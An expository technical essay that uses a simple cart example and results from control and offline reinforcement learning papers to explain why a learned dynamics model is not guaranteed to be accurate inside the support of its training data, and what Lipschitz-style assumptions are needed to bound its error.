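# Why staying inside the training data does not guarantee an accurate learned dynamics model

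## Learned dynamics models, training-data support and model error

A dynamics model is a rule that gives a physical system's next state from its current state and control input. Engineers have long derived such rules from physics, but they can also fit a function, today most often a neural network, to recorded data. The result is a learned dynamics model. Each record is a transition, which consists of a state, a control input and the state that followed. The model error at a state x and input u is the distance between the next state f̂(x, u) given by the learned model and the next state f(x, u) given by the system's true rule.

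A learned dynamics model is used in place of the real system when trials on that system would be slow, expensive or dangerous. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys the safety of such models and distinguishes three uses. A planner can use the model to compare candidate actions, a learning algorithm can train on trajectories the model generates, and an evaluator can test a finished controller inside the model. The survey also notes that optimisation makes model error worse, because a search for the best predicted outcome tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Many methods therefore trust a model only near its training data. They assume that the model is accurate there, which is often true but not guaranteed.

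### A cart, and a proof that fails

A small example makes the problem concrete. A cart of mass 1 kg runs on a straight track. A motor pushes it with a force u, in newtons, and drag resists with 0.5 N for every metre per second of speed v. The acceleration is then u − 0.5v, and if it stays constant over a time step of 0.1 s, the next speed is

v + 0.1(u − 0.5v) = 0.95v + 0.1u.

We assume this equation describes the cart exactly. At 1 m/s with a push of 2 N, the next speed is 1.15 m/s. The training data cover speeds up to 2 m/s and forces up to 5 N in both directions, so they fill a rectangle in the plane of speed and force. The person fitting the model has these transitions but not the equation.

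A controller that chooses the force from the speed closes the loop. Verifying the closed loop means proving that all its trajectories from some set of starting states have a wanted property, such as staying under a speed limit. When f is unknown, the proof has to use f̂ instead. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for computing reachable sets, which enclose every state the loop can reach, when the dynamics model and the controller are both neural networks. Because these sets are computed from the model, they may not enclose the real system's trajectories.

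Suppose the speed limit is 1.9 m/s, the controller applies u = 4.8 − 2v, and the learned model predicts speeds that are 0.03 m/s too low everywhere. In the model, the next speed is 0.75v + 0.45, so a cart starting from rest approaches 1.80 m/s without exceeding it, and the controller can be proved to respect the limit. On the real cart, the next speed is 0.75v + 0.48, so the speed approaches 1.92 m/s and exceeds the limit after 1.6 seconds. Every speed and force along the way lies inside the rectangle that the data cover.

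A bound on the model error makes the argument valid. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) require the error to be at most ε at every point of a region. The true next state then equals the model's prediction plus a disturbance d no larger than ε, so every trajectory of the system that stays in the region is also a trajectory of the disturbed model. A property proved for the model under all such disturbances therefore holds for the system too. For the cart, a disturbance of up to ε raises the ceiling from 1.80 to 1.80 + 4ε. If the error bound were 0.02 m/s, the ceiling would be 1.88 and the proof would still hold. The actual error of 0.03 m/s gives 1.92, so the proof fails, as it should.

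Getting ε is hard. Mathiesen and colleagues divide the region into boxes, enclose f in each box between linear functions and search exhaustively for a counterexample. This requires some prior knowledge of f. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) deals with an unknown system, but it also needs rigorous error estimates before its stability proof carries over to that system. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that transitions alone are not enough to bound the error, because each one reveals the error only at its own state-input pair. If nothing restricts the error elsewhere, a deterministic certifier that is never wrong must either give no answer or return a band of possible trajectories that can be arbitrarily wide. The paper therefore uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the error can change between points, which the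 user has to supply.

### What support is

Let P be the distribution that generated the state-input pairs in the training data. The support of P is the smallest closed set that has probability 1 under P. Equivalently, a pair belongs to the support exactly when every open ball around it, however small, has positive probability.

If an operator samples the cart's speeds and forces evenly over the rectangle, the support is the whole rectangle, including its edges. The support is the same if the operator spends 99.99% of the time below 0.5 m/s and scatters the remaining records over the whole rectangle. Being in the support therefore does not indicate how much data lie near a point. The definition of support also does not involve f or f̂, so it implies nothing about model error without further assumptions.

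We don't observe P directly, only a finite set of transitions. These are isolated points, and in a continuous space a new query will almost never land exactly on one of them. Every practical method therefore expands the points into a region, called the estimated support, and there are several ways to do this.

The union of balls is the region covered by balls of a fixed radius around each data point. *Estimation of surface area* (2020) describes this estimator, due to Devroye and Wise, as one of the most studied. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the points. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) identifies it as the maximum likelihood estimate when the true support is convex. A density level set contains the pairs whose estimated probability density exceeds some threshold c. A novelty detector is a function, trained on the data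 alone, that scores how unusual a query looks and rejects it if the score is above a cut-off. One common kind compresses the query, reconstructs it and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

These four methods can classify the same query differently. Suppose the cart's log is thinned until only two equal, tight clumps remain, one around a velocity of 1.5 m/s with a force of 4 N and the other around −1.5 m/s with −4 N. The query is the cart at rest with no force. The convex hull contains this point because it lies midway between the clumps, but a union of small balls and a density level set both exclude it. A novelty detector that compresses each velocity-force pair to its position along the line through the clumps reconstructs the midpoint perfectly and so accepts it. Two methods therefore count the query as inside the training data and two count it as outside, although the true outcome,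 that the cart stays at rest, doesn't depend on the method.

More data slowly improve the estimate of the support, the set of inputs that the training distribution covers. *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019) recounts that statisticians analysed convex hulls for convex domains and unions of balls for other domains. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) gives the condition for a union of balls to converge to the true support, which is that the radius must shrink to zero, but much more slowly than n^(−1/d), for n points in d dimensions. For 10,000 points in a unit cube, n^(−1/d) is 0.01 in two dimensions and about 0.46 in twelve, so for a robot with a dozen state and input variables, the radius is of the same order as the side of the cube. The theorem covers only the estimate of the support and does not bound the model's error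 there.

### Four meanings of "accurate"

Much of the confusion about support comes from using "accuracy" in different senses. In the sense closest to training practice, an accurate model has a small average error over the data distribution. Training usually minimizes the average squared prediction error, and a held-out test set drawn from the same distribution estimates the same kind of quantity. But a small average can hide large errors on a small part of the distribution. A cart model that is wrong by 0.001 m/s on 99.9% of the distribution and by 1 m/s on the rest has an average error of about 0.002 m/s.

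"Accurate" may instead mean that the model's error is small at one point. If a recorded transition is noise-free, an engineer can check this error at the recorded state-action pair. The fit error is the model error measured this way over the training points.

Verification requires a small error everywhere in a region, and Mathiesen and colleagues impose this condition. Because they want to bound the maximum error, their training objective adds the largest error in each batch to the average. They still certify the network after training, since a batch is only a sample. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) similarly bounds the gap between a mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator over the entire state space, including points without data. This bound does not include any difference between the simulator and reality.

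Finally, planning requires accurate rollouts, which are multi-step predictions made by feeding the model's outputs back in as inputs. If the cart model, whose one-step predictions are always 0.03 m/s too low, is given the same sequence of forces as the cart, its velocity error is 0.03 m/s after one step and 0.24 m/s after ten. The error levels off at 0.6 m/s because drag shrinks old errors by 5% per step. In a system that enlarged old errors by 5% per step, the same one-step error would grow to 0.38 m/s after ten steps and to about 78 m/s after a hundred.

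In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues studied how long a model rollout should be. They derived a worst-case bound from the model's average error on the data distribution and how far the new policy (the rule that picks the inputs) had moved from the one that collected the data. Taken literally, the bound implied a best rollout length of zero, meaning the model should not be used at all. They then measured how the error actually grew as the policy moved. It grew less steeply for models with more training data, and on that evidence they chose short rollouts that start from recorded states.

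If a model's error has a small bound over a region, the error is small at any given point in the region and on average over any distribution on it. The bound gives useful rollouts only if they stay in the region and the dynamics do not greatly amplify small deviations. In general, a small error at one point, a small average error, or useful rollouts do not imply a small bound over the region. Trusting a model because a query is within the training data's support therefore assumes such a bound over that support, whereas the model was trained to reduce average error.

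### How support became a reason for trust

The idea of staying inside the training data developed in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed log and cannot collect more data. The early work concerned value functions, which estimate the future reward of an action, rather than dynamics models. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) examined the errors that value functions make on actions missing from the log, and proposed that a policy should visit states and actions similar to those in the log.

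Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, replaced the requirement to match the log's action distribution with a looser support constraint. A policy that matches the distribution will be close to random if the logged actions were. They instead let the policy choose freely among actions to which the logging policy gave more than a threshold probability, and forbade the others. Their reason for the constraint was specific to value functions. A value function's training targets come from its own earlier estimates, so a bad value for an unfamiliar action spreads into familiar states. They did not prove that errors stay bounded on the support, but called this a reasonable assumption for highly expressive function approximators such as deep networks.

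Two papers in 2020 extended this concern to learned dynamics models. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) split the state-action space into known and unknown parts and sent any simulated trajectory that entered the unknown part to a halting state with a large penalty. They define a state-action pair as known if the model's predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to lie within a distance α of the true one. Nearby data help provide this guarantee and, according to the paper, so does a good representation, such as one based on physics. The unknown set can therefore be smaller than the set of pairs missing from the data. It can also include pairs where the model is accurate but its accuracy can't be guaranteed.

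Training-data support is not itself the criterion for trusting a learned dynamics model. Kidambi and colleagues could not guarantee model accuracy in practice, so they trained four models on the same data and treated a state-action pair as unknown when the models' predictions differed by more than a tunable threshold. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simplifies the idea further, describing this family of methods as penalising predictions at state-action pairs "not in the dataset", which effectively makes support the criterion.

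Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, departed more openly from a support rule by seeking policies that could leave the data when the gain was worth the risk. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the estimated model error. If the estimate is never below the true error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. In practice, they used the largest predicted standard deviation in an ensemble of models as the estimate, which they concede "lacks theoretical guarantees". On a task where a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump from recorded data of it running, the method scored 4,017, against 1,809 for the best episode in the data. The paper still assumes that models become increasingly inaccurate further from the data, which is the premise support methods rely on. Both designs remain in use. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats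 MOPO's penalty and MOReL's halting rule as components to combine within one framework.

### Lyapunov density models

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, made staying in the training data an explicit goal of control. They call a state-action pair in-distribution if its density under the training distribution exceeds a level c, and they observe that enforcing this one step at a time does not work. For example, the cart is inside the data at 2 m/s with a force of 5 N, but one step later it moves at 2.4 m/s, where there are no data for any force.

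Their remedy borrows from control theory, where a Lyapunov function assigns each state an energy that a suitable controller can keep from rising. A Lyapunov density model assigns a number G to each state-action pair under two conditions:

- G is never below the negative logarithm of the data density at that pair.
- From every pair, some next action exists that keeps G from rising.

A controller that starts with G at or below −log c can then keep the density at or above c forever. For the cart with evenly spread data, a pair qualifies if it lies in the rectangle and the next speed is also at most 2 m/s in either direction. At 2 m/s, this rules out every force above 1 N.

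Kang and colleagues train G on the same transitions as the dynamics model and use it to constrain a planner. On a simulated one-legged hopper, a loose threshold let the planner exploit the model's errors, and the hopper fell over. With a strict threshold, the hopper stayed in-distribution but stood still and failed the task. An intermediate threshold solved the task.

There is a good case for criteria of this kind. An engineer can estimate the support from the log alone, without an equation for the system or new experiments, and the same check works for any controller built on that log. It also blocks the worst failures. Suppose the fitted cart model contains a spurious term of 0.001v⁵. The term adds an error of 0.03 m/s at 2 m/s, but 100 m/s at 10 m/s. Training reduces error where there are data and leaves it unconstrained elsewhere, while planning favors actions whose results the model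 overestimates. Kidambi and colleagues saw this on three of four simulated robots. Without safeguards, their planner's performance could drop quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, while the guarded version kept improving almost steadily. Their safeguard used ensemble disagreement, so the experiment is better evidence for caution on unfamiliar inputs than for support membership as such.

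When setting up the problem, Kang and colleagues write that being in-distribution or in-support "does not necessarily guarantee that the learned models or ..." They adopt the condition because it is simple and widely used in earlier work. Their theorems guarantee density. To bound how far the planned reward can differ from the real one, they also assume that the reward error caused by the model's mispredictions is at most a constant divided by the square root of the data density. They do not derive this link between density and accuracy.

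## What must be added to support membership to bound the error

Data alone cannot establish that a model is accurate where the data are dense. Suppose an engineer logs 441 transitions of the cart on an even grid that covers the whole rectangle of speeds and forces, with points 0.2 m/s and 0.5 N apart. The centre of one grid cell, at 1.1 m/s and 2.25 N, is 0.27 from its nearest data points if 1 m/s and 1 N count as equal lengths. The cart's next speed from there is 1.27 m/s. Suppose a second system behaves exactly like the cart except within 0.26 of that point, where its next speed rises smoothly to a peak 10 m/s higher. Both systems produce the same 441 transitions, so a fitting method that uses only the log must return the same model for both. At the centre of the cell, that model is wrong by at least 5 m/s for one of them.

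The construction works for any finite data set and any point z* outside it. Choose a radius ρ smaller than the distance from z* to the nearest data point. Within ρ of z*, add to one component of the next state the function

M · exp(1 − 1/(1 − ‖z − z*‖²/ρ²)),

and add nothing elsewhere. This bump has height M at z*, is smooth everywhere and vanishes at every data point, and M can be as large as anyone likes.

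Both systems have the same support, so support membership does not rule out the second one. The query also lies in the convex hull of the data and in any union of balls with a radius of 0.3. Membership alone therefore does not bound the error.

Nobody expects a real cart to behave like this, because we assume that pushing a cart slightly harder makes it go slightly faster. The bump falls from 10 m/s to zero within a distance of 0.26, so its slope must be at least 38 somewhere, whereas the slope of the cart's true equation is below 1. Limiting the slope excludes the bump and allows nearness to the data to restrict the error.

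### From nearby data to an error bound

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, derive a bound of this kind for robot motion planning. Let z be a state-input pair and e(z) = f(z) − f̂(z) the difference between the true and predicted next states, so the model error is ‖e(z)‖. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of e over some region D, meaning ‖e(z) − e(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for any two pairs z and z′ in D.

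Take a query z and any training pair z̄ in D. Subtracting and adding the error at z̄ changes nothing:

e(z) = [e(z) − e(z̄)] + e(z̄).

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

‖e(z)‖ ≤ ‖e(z) − e(z̄)‖ + ‖e(z̄)‖ ≤ L‖z − z̄‖ + ‖e(z̄)‖.

The last term is the fit error at z̄. To cover the whole region at once, let z̄ be the training pair nearest to z. Its distance from z is at most the dispersion b, the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest training point. Its fit error is at most the largest fit error in D, e_max. Every z in D then satisfies

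‖e(z)‖ ≤ L·b + e_max.

Knuth and colleagues illustrate the bound with a one-dimensional system that has no control input. The true dynamics are curved, the learned model is a straight line, and D is the interval from −1 to 2. The Lipschitz constant of the error is 0.1919, the dispersion is 0.3633 and the largest fit error is 0.1161. The bound is therefore 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186, and more than 60% of it comes from the fit error. Halving the dispersion with extra data would lower the bound only to 0.151 if the other two numbers stayed the same. More data would not remove the fit error, because a straight line cannot match a curve.

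The constant L limits how quickly the error changes, not how quickly the system changes. The error can change slowly even when the system changes quickly, provided the model follows those changes. The cart model's prediction is 0.03 m/s too low everywhere, so its error is constant, L is zero, and the bound is exactly 0.03 m/s. A single clean transition would have revealed this error, which the failed proof did not account for, but extending the finding to the whole rectangle requires knowing that L is zero.

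For the model with the spurious term 0.001v⁵, the error has a slope of 0.08 at 2 m/s and a largest fit error of 0.032 m/s. On the grid above, the bound is 0.08 × 0.27 + 0.032 ≈ 0.054 m/s. The true maximum is 0.032 m/s, so the bound holds but is about two-thirds too high. A Lipschitz constant is valid only on the region where it was established, and the constant needed beyond the data can be far larger. At 10 m/s, for example, the slope of the same term is 50.

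### A trusted domain that leaves out some of the data

Knuth and colleagues use the bound to build a trusted domain, a region in which they claim the model error is at most ε = L·b + e_max. They first discard every training pair whose fit error exceeds the mean fit error by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, then take the union of balls of radius r around the remaining pairs. Apart from this filter, the domain resembles an ordinary estimate of the support. Because of the filter, a part of the state-input space with plenty of data can fall outside the domain if the model fits those data badly. A discarded pair stays inside only if the ball around a retained pair covers it. They tune the cut-off by hand, between three and eight standard deviations in their experiments, so the filter removes only extreme cases.

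A larger radius r gives the planner more room, but it also admits points farther from the data, which can raise the dispersion and the Lipschitz constant L. The algorithm starts from a small radius, estimates L on the resulting region, computes the error bound ε, and enlarges the balls until r exceeds ε. This eventually happens when L is below 1, because no point in the region is farther than r from a retained pair and ε is therefore at most L·r + e_max. If L reaches 1, the algorithm stops without a solution. Once r exceeds ε, a planner can keep a margin of ε from the edge of the domain, so the real system stays inside even when the model's error is as large as ε.

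The experiments give a direct check on ε. At each step, the controller picks the input that the model predicts will bring the system exactly to the next planned state, so the distance by which the system misses that state is the model error at that state-input pair. On a simulated two-dimensional system with 9,000 training points, ε was 0.215 and the largest miss over 70 pairs of start and goal was 0.199, so the bound held and was nearly tight. It also held for a simulated quadrotor, but ε was 0.134, more than ten times the largest miss of about 0.01. A planner with the same two-dimensional model but no trusted domain ended up, on average, as much as 8.7 from its planned path.

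### Estimating how fast the error changes

The error bound depends on L, which the training data alone do not determine. The slope of the error between two sampled points, ‖e(z) − e(z′)‖/‖z − z′‖, never exceeds L, so the largest slope in a sample usually underestimates it. Knuth and colleagues correct for this with extreme-value statistics, which describes how the maximum of many random draws behaves. Their method requires new transitions drawn independently from the trusted domain.

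The procedure samples many pairs of fresh points, records the steepest slope among them and repeats this to collect a set of maxima. If L is finite, the distribution of these maxima should approach a reverse Weibull distribution whose finite upper end is L. The procedure fits such a distribution, checks the fit with a standard statistical test and adds a margin so that the estimate exceeds the true L with a chosen probability, which is 0.975 in the experiments. The planner needs two more Lipschitz constants, both for parts of the learned model, and the probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%.

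That probability is valid only in the limit, as the number of pairs behind each maximum goes to infinity, which the paper acknowledges. With a finite number, the bump can still lie between the fresh samples, as it did between the training points, and then no sampled slope reveals it. Passing the statistical test does not rule this out, because the test shows only that the observed maxima are compatible with the assumed distribution. For a simulated seven-joint arm, the paper estimates L from 275 fresh samples. The estimate may well be good for a smooth simulated arm, but that is again an assumption about the arm.

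### A bound that varies from place to place

A single ε for the whole domain has to accommodate its worst point. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, remove this defect by skipping the last step of the derivation. The inequality holds for every training pair, so they apply it to all of them and keep the smallest result:

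‖e(z)‖ ≤ the minimum over i of (L‖z − zᵢ‖ + ‖e(zᵢ)‖).

Their model predicts the rate at which the state changes rather than the next state, but the same argument applies. The nearest training pair doesn't always give the smallest bound. Suppose L is 0.2, the nearest pair is 0.1 away with a fit error of 0.10, and another pair is 0.3 away with a fit error of 0.02. The nearest pair gives a bound of 0.12 and the farther one gives 0.08. A support score such as nearest-neighbour distance ignores the fit error, so it can rank two queries in the opposite order from the bound.

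Chou and colleagues train the model to reduce both L and the fit errors, since both enter the bound. Their training objective is the average squared error plus a penalty on the steepest slope of the error within each batch. They still estimate L after training, using extreme-value statistics.

Two comparison planners kept their plans inside the trusted domain but omitted the Lipschitz term. One used the average fit error as its assumed bound on the error everywhere, and the other used the largest fit error. Each planner used its bound to compute how far the system could stray from the plan. The table gives the number of trials in which the simulated system strayed farther than the computed distance.

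| Simulated system | Average fit error | Largest fit error | Place-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4 state variables | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50, with no plan found in 19 | 0 of 50 |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 14 of 65 | no plan found in any of 65 | 0 of 65 |
| Rope, 22 state variables | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Staying near the data and fitting them well was not enough to give a usable error bound. On the car and the quadrotor, using the largest fit error as the bound made it too high to plan with in many or all trials, because one badly fitted point set the limit for the whole domain. On the rope, the same bound was too low, because the error between training points can exceed the error at any of them. In the rope example described in detail, both comparison planners strayed close to the edge of the domain, where the unexpected error pushed the rope outside the domain and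 the controller lost control of it. These are only ten trials on one simulated rope, but a single violation refutes a claimed bound.

### The premises

For the bound to be valid and small enough to use, six things have to be true:

- The query lies near a training pair.
- The training pairs are closely spaced throughout the region.
- The error changes slowly between them.
- The fit error is small.
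- The recorded next states are the true ones.
- The recorded state and input determine the next state.

Support membership concerns only how close a query is to the data and how densely the data are spaced. With a finite log, a query can be in the true support and still be far from any data point, in a region where the data are sparse. Estimating the support as a union of balls around the data points does at least guarantee that every accepted query is within a known distance of one of them.

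Knuth and colleagues can check nearness and fit error directly, and the radius of the balls limits the spacing. They estimate how fast the error changes and assume the rest. Their training records contain the exact value of f(x, u), with no allowance for sensor error, and Chou and colleagues state explicitly that the training data are noiseless. Both papers assume deterministic dynamics. If two records had the same state and input but different next states, calculating the slope between them would require dividing by zero, and L would be infinite. Knuth and colleagues mention this case and leave stochastic systems to future work.

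The assumed premises are easy to overlook because the fit error hides them. An engineer measures that error against the recorded next state, so if every recorded next speed were 0.03 m/s too low, a model could match the log perfectly and still have the error that invalidated the cart's proof. The other premises can also fail independently. A patch of ice on the track would make the error change abruptly, and with an unrecorded load, speed and force would no longer determine the next speed.

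### Unlimited clean data

Support membership guarantees accuracy when the true dynamics are deterministic and continuous, the records are clean, and the learned model is continuous and has an average error of exactly zero over the data distribution P. The model error is then zero at every point of the support.

Suppose the error at some support point z₀ were η > 0. By continuity, the error would exceed η/2 throughout a small ball around z₀. Every ball around a support point has positive probability, so if this one has probability p, the average error would be at least p·η/2. This contradicts the assumption that the average error is zero. The proof needs only continuity, not a Lipschitz constant, because that average is exactly zero. With unlimited independent samples from P, every such ball eventually receives a sample, so the data also fill the support, and the dispersion of any bounded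 part of it shrinks to zero.

Even with unlimited data, the average error reaches zero only if the model is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics and training finds the right parameters. The straight-line model in the one-dimensional example would have at least roughly the same fit error no matter how many points it was trained on.

When the average error is small but nonzero, the error can still be large in places, but a Lipschitz constant limits how large. Suppose the cart's data are evenly spread over the rectangle, and the error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.08 and an average of 0.001 m/s. The error could form a cone 0.06 m/s high somewhere in the interior, about sixty times the average. A higher cone would push the average above 0.001 m/s.

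The limiting case explains why it seems reasonable to trust a model inside the support of its training data. If the model is wrong there, either the data or the training fell short of the limit, or the system or the records did not satisfy one of the premises.

### Allowing for noise with an explicit set

The premise of a determined and correctly recorded next state is the hardest to defend for a physical machine. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, weaken it. They assume that the next state is f(x, u) + w, where w is an unknown disturbance from a known bounded set. The state and input then determine the next state up to a band of known width. Their aim is to compute reachable sets directly from data, and their algorithm for nonlinear systems takes the current set of possible states and inputs through four operations at each time step:

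1. Fit a linear model to the data by least squares, centred on the current set.
2. Compare its predictions with all recorded next states, and enclose the differences in a box.
3. Widen the box by the noise set, because noise may have hidden part of the model's error in the data.
4. Move the current set through the linear model, then add the widened box, the noise set and a covering term for points that lie between the data.

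For the cart, suppose the recorded next speeds differ from the linear predictions by at most 0.010 m/s in either direction, and the noise is at most 0.002 m/s. The model's error at the data points could then be as large as 0.012 m/s, and the next speed could differ from the prediction by as much as 0.014 m/s, because new noise acts on the new step. The covering term is added to this. It depends on L*, here a Lipschitz constant for the system f itself, and on the covering radius δ, also called the dispersion. The box corresponds to the largest fit error in the bound of Knuth and colleagues, and the covering term to L·b.

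Alanwar and colleagues observe that the covering term vanishes as the amount of data goes to infinity and δ goes to zero. The noise set and the box remain, and the box must still contain all the error of a linear model applied to a nonlinear system. As in the limiting case, more data close the gaps between samples but do not correct a model of the wrong form.

The covering term is flawed as published. The proof bounds the change in f between a query and its nearest data point by L*·δ, but the set the algorithm adds extends only L*·δ/2 in each direction. The proof also evaluates the linear model at the data point, whereas the algorithm applies it at the query. The derivation by Knuth and colleagues avoids both problems because it uses the Lipschitz constant of the error, which accounts for the change in the model between the two points.

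The paper notes that L* and δ are also difficult to find. If the data are evenly spread, it suggests using the steepest slope between any two data points for L*, and the largest distance from a data point to its nearest neighbour for δ. The estimate of L* has the bias described above. The estimate of δ measures the distance between data points, but the proof needs the distance from an arbitrary point to the data. On the cart's grid, the suggested δ is 0.2 and the true δ is 0.27. On an equally spaced grid in twelve dimensions, the true δ is 1.7 times the suggested one. With the two tight clumps of data from the earlier example, the suggested δ would be tiny, although the cart at rest is more than 4 units from either clump.

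Both constants must also hold over every state and input the system can reach, and nobody knows this set before the calculation. Alanwar and colleagues say any set containing it can be used instead, but this requires more data or gives a wider result. In effect, the whole reachable set must be near the data, not just a single query.

The paper's experiments support including all the terms. On a simulated chemical reactor, an algorithm for linear systems that used the same kind of noise set, but not the box or the covering term, produced sets that failed to contain the true reachable states. The nonlinear algorithm gave wider sets, and on a small real vehicle its one-step predictions enclosed the measured path. The paper analyzes sensor noise, as opposed to disturbances that move the system itself, only for linear systems.

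Later work has mostly improved the model inside this scheme. In *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026) describe the state by a longer list of functions, such as squares and products of the state variables, chosen so that the dynamics become nearly linear in the new variables. A linear model then fits better and the box shrinks. In two simulations and on a small real car, the resulting sets were much tighter over long horizons than those from a plain linear fit.

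However, the premises have hardly changed, since the noise set must still be known and f must still be Lipschitz. Naderi and colleagues estimate L* and δ from the data with the 2021 procedure, and they still use a covering term half as wide as their own inequality gives. They contrast their deterministic guarantee with statistical methods, whose results are guaranteed correct only with a stated probability. But a deterministic guarantee holds only if its constants are right, and here two of them are estimates, with no stated probability that they are large enough.

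## Gaps between data points and abrupt changes in the dynamics

The Lipschitz bound on model error is small only if the training pairs lie close together and the error changes slowly between them. Keeping the pairs close together takes more data as the number of variables grows. The error does not change slowly wherever a machine's behaviour shifts abruptly, for example when a robot's foot touches the ground.

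### How many points it takes to cover a region

If we rescale every state variable and control input to run from 0 to 1, the region to cover is a d-dimensional unit cube. If every query must have a training point within 0.1 of it in every coordinate, each training point covers a cube with sides of 0.2 and a volume of 0.2^d. Covering the whole region therefore takes at least 1/0.2^d = 5^d points.

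The minimum is 25 points in two dimensions and 15,625 in six. A typical quadrotor model has 12 state variables (position, orientation and their rates of change) and four inputs, one for each rotor, so d = 16 and the minimum is about 1.5 × 10^11 points. At 100 transitions per second, recording them would take 48 years, even if every transition landed where it was needed. Random points are less efficient because many land where there are already data. Putting at least one random point in each of the 5^d small cubes takes, on average, about 10 times the minimum number of points in six dimensions and 26 times in sixteen.

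Even this coverage is coarse. A query that differs from the training point by 0.1 in all sixteen coordinates is a Euclidean distance of 0.4 away, so the Lipschitz term can reach 0.4L. Halving that term requires points twice as dense along every axis, which multiplies their number by 2^16, or 65,536. If the error changes twice as fast as expected, keeping the same bound also requires 65,536 times as many points.

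These counts assume the model must be accurate throughout the cube. If the quadrotor only hovers and turns gently, it stays in a small part of the cube, and the model needs far fewer points. Symmetry also reduces the number. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (Xu, Heiden and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot's state relative to its own body, because the robot's motion does not depend on where it is or which way it faces, as long as its contacts with the surroundings are the same. For a quadrotor in open air, this removes the three position coordinates and the heading, which lowers the minimum to 5^12, or about 2.4 × 10^8 points, and the recording time to four weeks.

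### A friction peak that the data miss

Wide gaps between data points do little harm if the dynamics do not change abruptly within them. But suppose the cart's frame vibrates at speeds near 1 m/s, and the vibration slows the cart. The extra slowing is 0.2 m/s per step at 1 m/s and falls linearly to zero at 0.98 and 1.02 m/s. This friction peak occupies 1% of the speed range from −2 to 2 m/s.

An engineer logs 100 transitions at speeds picked uniformly at random. Each one misses the peak with probability 0.99, so all of them miss it with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. If they all miss it, a model without the peak can match every record perfectly. A test set of another 100 random transitions also has a 37% chance of missing the peak, and the model's test error would then be zero. The engineer needs 299 transitions for a 95% chance of hitting the peak at least once.

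If the model is otherwise exact, its root-mean-square error over the speed range is 0.2 × √(0.01/3) ≈ 0.012 m/s. Its worst error is 0.2 m/s, about 17 times as large.

The error bound does not reveal the problem either. The error rises by 0.2 m/s over a distance of 0.02 m/s, so its true Lipschitz constant is 10. But the error is zero at every sampled point, so every slope between two samples is zero, and so are the estimated Lipschitz constant and the bound. As with the bump between the grid points, extreme-value statistics cannot correct this. With the true constant, the bound would be valid, but reducing it to 0.03 m/s would require every speed to be within 0.003 m/s of a recorded one, which takes 667 evenly spaced speeds instead of 100.

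A model trained on a data point at the peak can still get the peak's width wrong. The even grid of 441 transitions from the earlier example happens to include the speed 1 m/s. The neighbouring grid speeds are 0.8 and 1.2 m/s, so a model that interpolates in a straight line gets the height of the peak right but makes it ten times too wide. At 0.98 m/s it predicts 0.18 m/s of extra slowing where there is none. If the engineer had shifted the grid by 0.1 m/s, the data would have missed the peak altogether.

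How much the missing peak matters depends on the controller. The controller from the failed proof takes the cart from rest through speeds of 0.48, 0.84 and 1.11 m/s, skipping the peak. Another controller is meant to hold the cart at 1 m/s, which lies within the peak, though the peak covers only 1% of the data distribution. This controller applies 0.5 N, and the model predicts that the speed will stay at 1 m/s, but the real cart slows to 0.8 m/s.

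### Contact as a near-jump

The friction peak has a finite slope, and enough samples will reveal it. Contact between hard objects can cause much steeper changes. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) illustrates this with a point mass that starts 1 m above springy ground. A network is given the mass's starting velocity and has to predict its velocity one second later. If the mass starts upward at more than about 3.9 m/s, it is still in the air after one second, falling at up to nearly 6 m/s. If it starts somewhat more slowly, it has landed and is almost at rest.

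The outcome switches more sharply when the ground's stiffness k is higher. Soft ground with k = 100 stops the mass in about 0.1 s, and stiff ground with k = 2,500 in about 0.02 s. The switch therefore spans about 0.6 m/s of starting velocity on soft ground and 0.12 m/s on stiff ground. Parmar and colleagues trained 100 networks for each stiffness, each on 20 noisy data points spread over a range of 8 m/s. On average, 1.5 of the 20 points fall within the switch on soft ground and 0.3 on stiff ground. The mean squared error against the true dynamics was about five times as large on stiff ground, and the networks disagreed more with one another.

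With perfectly rigid ground, the velocity would jump at a single starting value. More data cannot remove the worst error there. *CHyLL* (2025), discussing systems that switch between modes, notes that neural networks "can not uniformly approximate the discontinuous functions". The usual networks are continuous, so their predictions just to the left and right of the jump are almost equal. The true values differ by the height of the jump, so the prediction on one side must be wrong by at least about half that height, or nearly 3 m/s for the falling mass. Extra data can still lower the average error by narrowing the interval in which such errors occur. The earlier proof that unlimited clean data guarantee accuracy does not apply here, because it assumed continuous dynamics.

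### Error against stiffness

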